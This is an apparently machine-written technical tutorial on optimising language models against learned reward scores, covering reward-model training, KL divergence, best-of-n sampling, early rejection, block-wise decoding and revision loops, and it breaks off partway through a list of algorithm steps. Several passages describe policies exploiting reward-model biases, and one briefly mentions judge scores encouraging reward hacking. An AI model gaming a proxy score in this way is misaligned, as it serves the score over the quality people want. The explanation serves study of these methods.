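# Optimising a language model against a learned reward score: best-of-n sampling, repeated revision and policy optimisation

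## Reward models and the two places their scores are used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human judgements, mostly about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They use it in place of the humans, who are too slow and too expensive to read everything a language model writes. The score has two uses. While a model is answering users, a program can generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or send a low-scoring answer back for rewriting. During training, an algorithm can change the model itself so that its later answers score higher. Both methods work up to a point, after which the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, because the score is only an estimate of quality.

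### Policies

A language model can give many answers to the same prompt, because it builds each answer out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each token from a probability distribution. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before any optimisation against the score. It has usually had some training on example answers.

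To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives the model only two possible answers to the prompt "Why is the sky red at sunset?" Answer A is the explanation that light from a low sun crosses more air, which scatters most of the blue out of the beam. Answer B is the false claim that the sun cools down in the evening. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

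A reward model learns from a labeller's choices between pairs of outputs, and it is a language model with its output layer replaced. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model already trained to summarise and added a *scalar head*, a small linear layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token.

To connect two such numbers with one human choice, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

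$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose early in training the network gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.8. The difference is −0.6, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Each update raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient on each score is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.65 at this stage. Later the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is now 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, the loss has dropped to 0.31, and the probability given to the wrong choice has dropped to 0.27.

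If different labellers judge the same pair, the loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals the log odds of their choices. A gap of one point therefore means that about 73% of labellers would pick the higher-scoring answer. The gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is, so a small flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half the labellers miss.

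Collecting pairs one at a time is slow, so Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same prompt are closely related. They prevented this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

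### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves their difference at 1, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. The constant can also vary between prompts, such as 10 for the sunset question and −3 for a question about tax. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) formally defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences. They also lead to the same best policy when training penalises distance from the reference, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them.

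The zero point is therefore a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Both applied a single shift to all prompts, which doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts. If an answer to the sunset question scores 1.5 and an answer to the tax question scores 0.9, that doesn't reliably mean the first is better, because the loss never compared them. These offsets don't affect picking the best of several answers to one prompt, but they can make a fixed pass mark across many prompts unreliable. The scale does matter, because doubling every score would raise the predicted probability from 73% to 88%.

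### Proxy score and true reward

The reward model outputs a *proxy score*. The *true reward* is the quality someone wants from the answer, which no one can read directly from a network's output. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert describes the proxy as at best correlated with a model's performance in use.

To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so on ordinary answers the reward models predicted a labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller would.

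Some of the remaining errors are systematic, though. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries. Random errors partly cancel over many answers, but an optimiser can raise the score by exploiting a consistent bias.

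Measuring the true reward takes many human labels, so experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward model*, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This let them optimise against a proxy and measure the "true" reward at every stage. However, a gold model has blind spots too, and a proxy with the same architecture may share some of them.

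### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so it helps to know how far an optimised policy has drifted from the reference. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or 0.37 nats. If the new policy always gave A, the divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. It would be larger if the reference gave A less often. With a reference probability of 0.01, for example, it would be log 100, or 4.6 nats.

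Every procedure in this field tries to get a high score at a small divergence. One standard way to write that down is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\tau$, the *KL coefficient*, sets the price of moving (many papers write it β). With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the reference policy averages 1.0. Moving A to 0.9 lifts the average to 1.4, and with $\tau$ at 0.5 the net value is 1.22. Moving A all the way to 1 lifts the average to 1.5 but the net value falls to 1.15, so it pays to stop short. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model met in training. It is a blunt instrument for the second purpose. As Gao and colleagues point out, a small and well-aimed change can alter behaviour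 a great deal within a small KL budget, and a policy can also run up a large divergence that affects neither proxy nor gold score.

### One prompt, two uses

The first use, at inference time, leaves the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) unchanged. Suppose a user types the sunset question. A program might draw four answers from the reference policy, score each and show the user the best one, which is *best-of-n sampling* with n = 4. The user gets B only if all four draws are B, which happens one time in sixteen. A *revision loop* instead revises a single answer until it reaches a *target score* set by the developer. If the target is 1 and the model writes B, which scores 0.5, the program puts B and its score back into the prompt and asks for a better answer. The loop stops when the model produces A, which scores 1.5. Because the weights haven't changed,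 the model is still equally likely to produce A or B when the next user types the same question, and the program has to generate the extra answers again.

The second use is *policy optimisation*, where the question is one of thousands used in training. The model answers it several times, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like A more probable. Suppose training raises the probability of A to 0.9. A single sample will then be A nine times in ten, and the reward model no longer has to run. What the model learned on this prompt, including anything it learned from the reward model's mistakes, also carries over to prompts outside the training set.

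Using the score to select samples and using it to train the policy have similar effects. Both move probability towards high-scoring answers, so errors in the score affect both. Best-of-four sampling changes no weights, but the user in effect gets answers from a new policy, which gives A with probability 0.94 and B with probability 0.06, and whose divergence from the reference is 0.46 nats. The two uses differ in when they require computation. Training a summariser with 6.7 billion parameters took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days, whereas sampling needs no policy training but uses more computation on every prompt.

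### Where the method came from

According to Ouyang and colleagues, learning a reward from human preferences began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and reached language models within two years. Three OpenAI projects then developed the method into the form described above. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarising Reddit posts and released a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

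A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They tried both uses of the score with the same reward model, and their best system sampled 64 answers and kept the one with the highest score. Its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins, counting ties as half, was 56% against answers from the people who had demonstrated the task.

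Ouyang and colleagues moved from single tasks to general instructions with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Training on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then optimising the policy against it became the standard recipe, which ChatGPT made famous.

### What scores answers in 2025 and 2026

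The RLHF Book still calls the scalar Bradley-Terry model the most common kind of reward model. It is fast because it produces a score in one pass through the network, but it outputs no explanation of that score. *C2* (2026) describes scalar models as sensitive to superficial features and weak outside the domain of their training data.

A *generative reward model*, or judge, writes an assessment and then gives its verdict. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA took a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it further for judging. It takes two answers, reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, then outputs a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. Judging answers in pairs is awkward for policy optimisation, which needs one number per answer. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gets that number by comparing every pair of answers to a prompt and aggregating the results, so the number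 of judgements grows roughly with the square of the number of answers.

Sources disagree on whether judges are better than scalar models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies to claim that judges generalise better, while the RLHF Book reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found scalar models ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but judges improved much more as size increased to 32 billion. Training also matters a lot. On pairs of creative-writing samples in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf judge matched the gold labels 60.0% of the time, and a judge trained by reinforcement learning matched them 83.2% of the time. These accuracies were measured on a fixed set of pairs, which is an easier test than staying accurate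 while a policy optimises against the judge.

*Rubric graders* split the verdict into parts. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for the prompt, a second marks each criterion 1 or 0 with a reason, and the score is the weighted average of the marks. For the sunset question, the criteria might be "mentions scattering" (weight 2), "mentions the longer path through air" (weight 1) and "uses at most two sentences" (weight 1). An answer that meets only the first two scores 3/4. The marks show which criterion the answer failed, which is an advantage over a single score. But the rubric is a proxy too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested generated rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. In one medical case, the rubric gave an unsupported inference more credit than a response that kept to the evidence.

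For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, researchers also use *outcome reward models*, which predict whether a solution will end in a correct answer, and *process reward models*, which score each step. Both learn from labels of correctness instead of preference, but their scores are still predictions.

Some answers can be scored by an exact check instead of a reward model. A unit test runs a program and compares the output with the expected one, and a maths checker compares the final answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reserves the term "verifiable rewards" for such deterministic checks and treats rubric scores separately, because those depend on the quality of the model doing the grading. An exact check can be incomplete, as when the tests miss a bug, but confident prose will not change its result. Few qualities of an answer can be checked this way. *Rubrics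 from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that a single instruction may set a word limit, which a program can check, and also ask for vivid language, which a program cannot check.

Some developers therefore combine the two. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions. To train it, its developers mixed a judge's rubric score with pass-or-fail results from executable checks in a ratio of nine to one. They say the checks curbed the reward hacking that the judge's open-ended scores would otherwise encourage.

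## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling works with any scorer that can put several answers to one prompt in order. Given a prompt $x$, a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a reward model $r$ and a number $n$, a program takes four steps:

1. Draw $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Compute the score $r(x, y_i)$ of each answer.
3. Find the answer with the highest score, breaking any tie at random.
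4. Return that answer and discard the rest.

The draws have to be random. At a sampling temperature of zero the model always takes its most probable next token, and all $n$ answers come out the same. Nakano and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which they had tuned with human evaluations. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all leaves the same winner. (Soft best-of-n, a hedged variant that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse, replaces step 3 with a random choice that favours high scores.)

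### The distribution of the winner

Selection changes how often each answer reaches the user by a factor that depends only on the answer's rank. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile, the share of reference draws that score below it. If scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, a single reference draw is equally likely to land at any percentile between 0 and 1. The winner of $n$ draws lies at or below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's percentile is the derivative, $n u^{n-1}$.

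Best-of-n multiplies an answer's reference probability by this same density. With $n = 4$, the best answers become four times as likely, an answer at the median becomes half as likely, and the worst answers are almost never chosen. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was.

The win rate against a single reference draw, judged by the proxy score, is the winner's average percentile:

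$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\, du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Suppose we draw $n+1$ answers from the same model, give $n$ of them to best-of-n and keep one as the opponent. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability $1/(n+1)$.

For the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the factor $n u^{n-1}$ and average it over the winner's distribution:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

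The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under the winner's density.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by proxy score | Expected highest of $n$ standard normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 3.24 |

The last column shows how many standard deviations above the average the highest score is expected to be, if the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. Each time the number of answers quadruples, the gain is smaller. Going from one answer to four adds 1.03, from four to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds less than 0.6. The divergence also grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 answers per prompt and reached a divergence of only about 10 nats.

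The win rates in the table are measured by the same proxy score that selected the answers, and human labellers prefer the selected answers less often. At $n = 64$ the formula gives 98%, but when Nakano and colleagues compared their best-of-64 answers with unselected answers from the same 175-billion-parameter model, labellers preferred the selected ones 68% of the time. Part of the gap is noise, since labellers often disagree about the same pair. The rest comes from differences between what the proxy score rewards and what the labellers wanted.

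### Where the KL formula overstates the change

Many papers treat $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. The derivation above assumed no two draws tie, but a real model can produce the same answer twice, and a repeated draw moves the distribution less than a new one would.

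The exact distribution comes from the same argument about maxima. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a reference draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different answers have different scores, then

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, a poor one, a fair one and a good one:

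| Answer | Score | Reference probability | $F(y)$ | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | $0.70^4 = 0.240$ |
| Fair | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | $0.95^4 - 0.70^4 = 0.574$ |
| Good | 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | $1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$ |

The divergence is

$$0.240 \log\frac{0.240}{0.70} + 0.574 \log\frac{0.574}{0.25} + 0.185 \log\frac{0.185}{0.05} = 0.46 \text{ nats},$$

whereas the formula gives 0.64. The win rate also falls short of its formula, at 0.74 instead of 0.80, because the winner and the opponent are sometimes the same answer and a tie counts as half. Beirami and colleagues proved that $n/(n+1)$, too, is an upper bound.

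The gap between the actual divergence and the formula's value widens as $n$ grows. Once best-of-n returns the good answer nearly every time, increasing $n$ further barely changes the policy, so the actual divergence levels off at $\log(1/0.05)$, or 3.0 nats. The formula's value is 5.9 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps rising without limit.

The formula's error depends on how often the model repeats itself. If the reference policy gives no answer a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n = 16$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is usually safe for paragraph-length answers. It is much less accurate for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose at an $n$ of only about 20.

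They also propose an estimate that uses one extra piece of information, the probability $\varepsilon$ that the reference policy gives to the answer best-of-n returned. If $q = (1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the chance that all $n$ draws miss that answer, the estimate is

$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon} + q\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\log q)\right).$$

In the three-answer example, the estimator averages 0.55, about halfway between the true value and the value given by the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. Single estimates can vary a lot when a rare, high-scoring answer appears in some batches but not others.

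Plots of reward against divergence have therefore often overstated how far best-of-n sampling diverges from the original model. Its real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as those plots show.

### Results for every n from one pool of answers

Naively measuring the quality of the winning answers takes many samples. One estimate of best-of-64 quality uses 64 answers, a steady average needs many such batches, and best-of-32 needs separate batches. In an appendix to *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer samples. They draw one pool of $N$ answers to a question and compute the winner's average quality over every possible subset of size $n$.

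Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by the score used for selection, from the lowest, $S_1$, to the highest, $S_N$. The answer $S_i$ wins a subset if it is in the subset and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. That is true of $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ subsets out of $\binom{N}{n}$. If $R(S_i)$ is the quality of answer $S_i$ according to some second judge, the estimate is

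$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R(S_i).$$

In an invented example, a second judge scores a pool of four answers 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, listed from lowest to highest proxy score. For $n = 2$ there are six possible subsets, and the answer with the higher proxy score wins each one. The first answer wins none, and the others win one, two and three, so the estimated judge score is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 6, or 0.68. The estimate is 0.53 for $n = 1$ and 0.68 for $n = 3$. It falls to 0.60 for $n = 4$ because the answer with the highest proxy score is not the one the judge scores highest.

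The estimator is unbiased, but it averages over fewer answers as $n$ approaches $N$, and at $n = N$ it uses only one answer per question. Estimates for neighbouring values of $n$ also share samples, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaging over many questions helps with both problems.

Nakano and colleagues evaluated the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, because the original model's scores would be too high for the answers it had selected. The second model's predictions closely matched human preferences up to $n = 64$. They expected its predictions to become too high at much larger $n$, since selection would eventually exploit errors that both models share. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator to trace the proxy and gold scores at every $n$ up to their maximum.

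### What the extra answers cost

Every prompt requires $n$ generations and $n$ scorings. The waiting time grows much less than the computation, because a GPU can generate many answers in parallel until its memory is full. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit 120 answers at once on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Best-of-480 therefore needed four GPUs, or four rounds on one GPU and four times the wait. They put the values of $n$ used in practice at 4 to 128, and warned that matching the best trained policies might take 1,000 to 60,000. The user also sees nothing until the longest answer is finished, because the program can't choose the best answer until then.

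A developer with a fixed amount of computation per question can use it to draw more answers or to run a larger model. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of sampling was usually efficient. The efficient combinations they chose were 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion, so the number of answers and the model size both increased with the available computation. These settings use the same $n$ for every question, although a program can also decide how many answers to draw as it goes.

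### Dropping weak answers early

Many of the $n$ answers go wrong in the first few sentences, and finishing them wastes computation. Sun and colleagues tested whether reward model scores could identify these answers early. They generated 1,000 answers to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each answer after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. Stopping every answer whose early score was below that of the answer with the highest final score would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and returned the same answer.

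No program can apply that rule, because it doesn't know in advance which answer will win. *Speculative rejection* replaces it with a rule that depends on memory:

1. Start generating far more answers than the GPU could hold to the end.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the answers so far and stop the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$.
3. Continue the others, and repeat step 2 each time memory fills up.
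4. Return the finished answer with the highest final score.

Speculative rejection also uses memory that ordinary best-of-n leaves empty early on, when every answer is still short. With the base model Llama-3-8B, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the score that speculative rejection reached on one. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, whose shorter answers fill memory fewer times and so trigger fewer rounds of rejection. Some of the gain may come from software, since Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n with a standard library routine and their own method on a more efficient system.

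A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer, so GPT-4-Turbo compared the outputs of speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with those of best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection with $\alpha$ at 0.5 won 66% of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. On Mistral-7B, however, best-of-3,840 won 76% and speculative rejection 69%.

The early score is the weak point because reward models are trained on complete answers, and a good answer can start poorly. For example, an explanation that begins with a common misconception to correct it could score poorly when candidates are rejected. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation between early and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt. They suggest adapting $\alpha$ to this correlation but left that for later work.

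### Selecting block by block

A program can also choose among short continuations instead of whole answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the model writes $n$ candidate blocks of, say, 32 tokens. The program keeps the best block, appends it to the answer and has the model write $n$ candidates for the next block. It repeats this until the answer ends. The user can start reading as soon as the program has chosen the first block.

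To see why this needs fewer samples, suppose an answer has eight blocks and the model writes a good block a quarter of the time. An answer made entirely of good blocks then comes up once in about 65,000 draws, and finding one with 95% probability takes nearly 200,000 draws. With 16 candidates per block, the chance of having at least one good candidate for every block is 92%. This calculation assumes that the program can do the hard part, which is identifying the good blocks.

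An ordinary reward model isn't built to score unfinished answers, so Mudgal and colleagues trained a *prefix scorer*, which estimates the average final score if the reference policy were to complete the answer. In their preferred training method, the target for a finished answer is its actual score. The target for an unfinished one is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities for that token. Training therefore passes information about the final score back from the ends of answers to their beginnings.

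When the reward was the length of the answer, block-by-block selection with 6 candidates per block achieved about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved the answers substantially but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence, and it also fell short on summaries. The likely cause is the prefix scorer, which picked the answer people preferred in 63% of held-out pairs of complete answers, compared with 71% for the reward model. Helpfulness is also harder than length to predict from half an answer. Smaller blocks generally worsened the trade-off between reward and divergence. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-n would have disappeared.

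*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that selecting among 4 candidates every 16 tokens beat best-of-16 over whole answers of 256 tokens. It scored answers on several objectives and compared the methods by the lowest of the resulting rewards, on 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The two findings are compatible, because this comparison held the number of candidates roughly fixed and Mudgal and colleagues held the divergence fixed. Each round of selection adds to the divergence from the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues showed that the divergence of block-by-block selection is at most the number of blocks times $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For 16 blocks and 4 candidates per block, the limit is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16 over whole answers. The actual divergence may be well below the limit, but the higher reward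 probably came with a much larger divergence. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to less than 10 nats, because policies beyond that show significant signs of overfitting.

### Answers the model never samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling can only return an answer that the model has written. If the reference policy produces a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws is good is $1 - (1-p)^n$. In the three-answer example, $p$ is 0.05, so best-of-4 finds the good answer 18.5% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 draws. If $p$ is one in a thousand, that takes about 3,000 draws, and if $p$ is one in a million, about 3 million. A perfect reward model would not reduce the number of draws needed, because it can only select from the answers that have been drawn.

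Beirami and colleagues simulated a case with five possible answers, in which the reference model had a one in 10,000 chance of producing the best one. The divergence levelled off at small $n$ and moved again only when $n$ approached 10,000. Someone who watched the scores over the first few hundred draws would have concluded that the model could not produce a better answer.

Theorists describe this limit with a *coverage* constant. Aminian and colleagues define it through the tilted policy, $\pi_\tau$, which is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\tau)$ and which best-of-n can closely approximate:

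$$C(x) = \sum_y \frac{\pi_\tau(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The constant is large when the reference policy rarely produces the answers that are most likely under the tilted policy. In the three-answer example, it approaches 1/0.05, or 20, as $\tau$ shrinks and the tilted policy's probability concentrates on the good answer.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is impractical for finding an answer that the model would write only once in a billion attempts. A large enough $n$ could in principle produce it, because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, but many samplers cut off unlikely tokens, which can reduce that probability to exactly zero. Finding such an answer in practice requires raising its probability, either by adding new information to the prompt or by changing the model's weights.

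## Revising an answer repeatedly using its score

A revision loop adds new information to the prompt. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the original prompt may become quite likely once a critique has pointed out what was missing. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model drafts an answer to the prompt $x$.
2. The reward model scores the draft, and the program stores it as the current answer.
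3. The program writes a new prompt containing $x$, the current answer and some feedback.
4. The model writes a new answer, and the reward model scores that too.
5. The program either accepts the new answer as the current one or rejects it.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until a stopping rule ends the loop, such as a target score or a limit on rounds.

Unlike independent samples, rounds of revision can't run in parallel, so ten rounds take about ten times as long as one. Revision also lacks best-of-n's limit on how much more likely an answer can become, because feedback can redirect the model completely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly argues that for prompts in general, limiting the length of the added text doesn't limit the change in behaviour, because one line can have a large effect.

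### What to feed back

The simplest feedback is the score alone. "Your answer scored 0.5" is of little use to the model, because a reward model's zero point is set by convention and the number doesn't identify a fault. Listing several earlier answers with their scores is more useful, since the model can compare them.

Unlike a score, a written critique identifies a fault in the answer. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so a language model has to write the critique, often the same model that wrote the answer. The critique is then a guess at why the score was low, and a wrong guess leads to a pointless edit.

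The program can also show the language model a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer side by side. This uses the reward model only to rank answers to the same prompt, which is what it was trained to do. The language model still has to infer what makes one answer better.

Asking for a critique doesn't always help. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts for a second attempt. One was "Please re-answer", and the other asked the model to find and fix problems in its previous response. "Please re-answer" worked better on competition mathematics, and the two worked about equally well on programming.

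### What to keep

A loop that always accepts the latest answer can lose a good one to a single bad rewrite. The usual alternative is to keep the best answer so far and replace it only if a new one scores higher. A program can also keep a population, meaning every answer with its score, and choose from it each round.

Keeping the best so far guarantees that the proxy score never falls. If $b_t$ is the best answer after $t$ rounds and $y_t$ is the answer written in round $t$, then

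$$r(b_t) = \max\big(r(b_{t-1}),\, r(y_t)\big) \ge r(b_{t-1}).$$

The true reward has no such guarantee. Suppose both rewards are on the same scale and write the proxy score as $r = R + e$, where $R$ is the true reward and $e$ is the reward model's error. The change in true reward is then

$$R(b_t) - R(b_{t-1}) = \big[r(b_t) - r(b_{t-1})\big] - \big[e(b_t) - e(b_{t-1})\big].$$

The acceptance rule prevents a revision from lowering the score, but it doesn't limit how much the revision can increase the error, which is the amount by which the score overstates the answer's quality. If a revision adds 0.4 to the score and 0.6 to the error, the program accepts it even though the answer gets worse by 0.2.

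A softer rule sometimes accepts a lower score, which lets the loop leave a dead end. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Through Iterative Refinement*, developed one for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in its tokens over many steps. Their program masks some tokens again, has the model refill them, and accepts the new version with probability

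$$\min\big(1,\ \exp\big((r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\tau\big)\big).$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5, a version that scores 0.5 lower is accepted 37% of the time. Lee and colleagues proved that under their masking procedure the results converge to the tilted policy, so $\tau$ controls how far the loop moves from the reference. The proof doesn't apply to a loop that asks for a better answer, because the formula doesn't correct for how that request steers the model. Their method also beat best-of-n at equal computation, although success was measured by the same reward that guided the revisions.

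The designer must also decide how much history to keep in the prompt, and less is often better. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models retranslate a text up to 30 times. Showing only the first and most recent translations gave better results on almost every metric than showing all of them, and the shorter prompts cost less.

### Three rounds on one question

In this invented example, the reward model slightly favours longer answers. The program prompts the language model to explain why the sky is red at sunset and gives it a written critique after each answer. A physicist outside the loop marks each answer out of 10.

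| Round | Answer | Proxy score | Physicist's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The sun cools down in the evening | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | Light from the low sun crosses more air, which scatters most of the blue out of the beam | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | The same explanation, plus the claim that a red sunset guarantees fine weather the next day | 1.9 | 5 |
| 3 | The explanation without the weather claim, plus a short comparison with noon | 1.7 | 9 |

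The first critique of the draft is that the sun's temperature doesn't change in the evening, and the model corrects its explanation. The second is that the answer needs more detail, and the model adds a false detail. The third is that the answer should keep to the cause of the colour, and the model removes the false detail.

A program that keeps the highest-scoring answer rejects the third revision, because its score of 1.7 is below the earlier 1.9, and returns the answer with the false weather claim. A program that keeps the latest answer returns the best explanation, but only because of when the loop ended. If the loop had ended after round 2, this program would have returned the false claim too. A program that keeps all four answers could have a second scorer choose among them at the end.

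### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, built a loop that combines a population with side-by-side feedback. It has two settings, the number of answers per round, $N$, and the number of revision rounds, $D$:

1. The model writes $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the program stores them all in a cache.
2. The program takes the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer from the cache.
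3. The model explains in writing the strengths of the first and the weaknesses of the second.
4. The model turns this explanation into instructions for improvement.
5. The model writes $N$ new answers that follow the instructions, and the program scores them and adds them to the cache.
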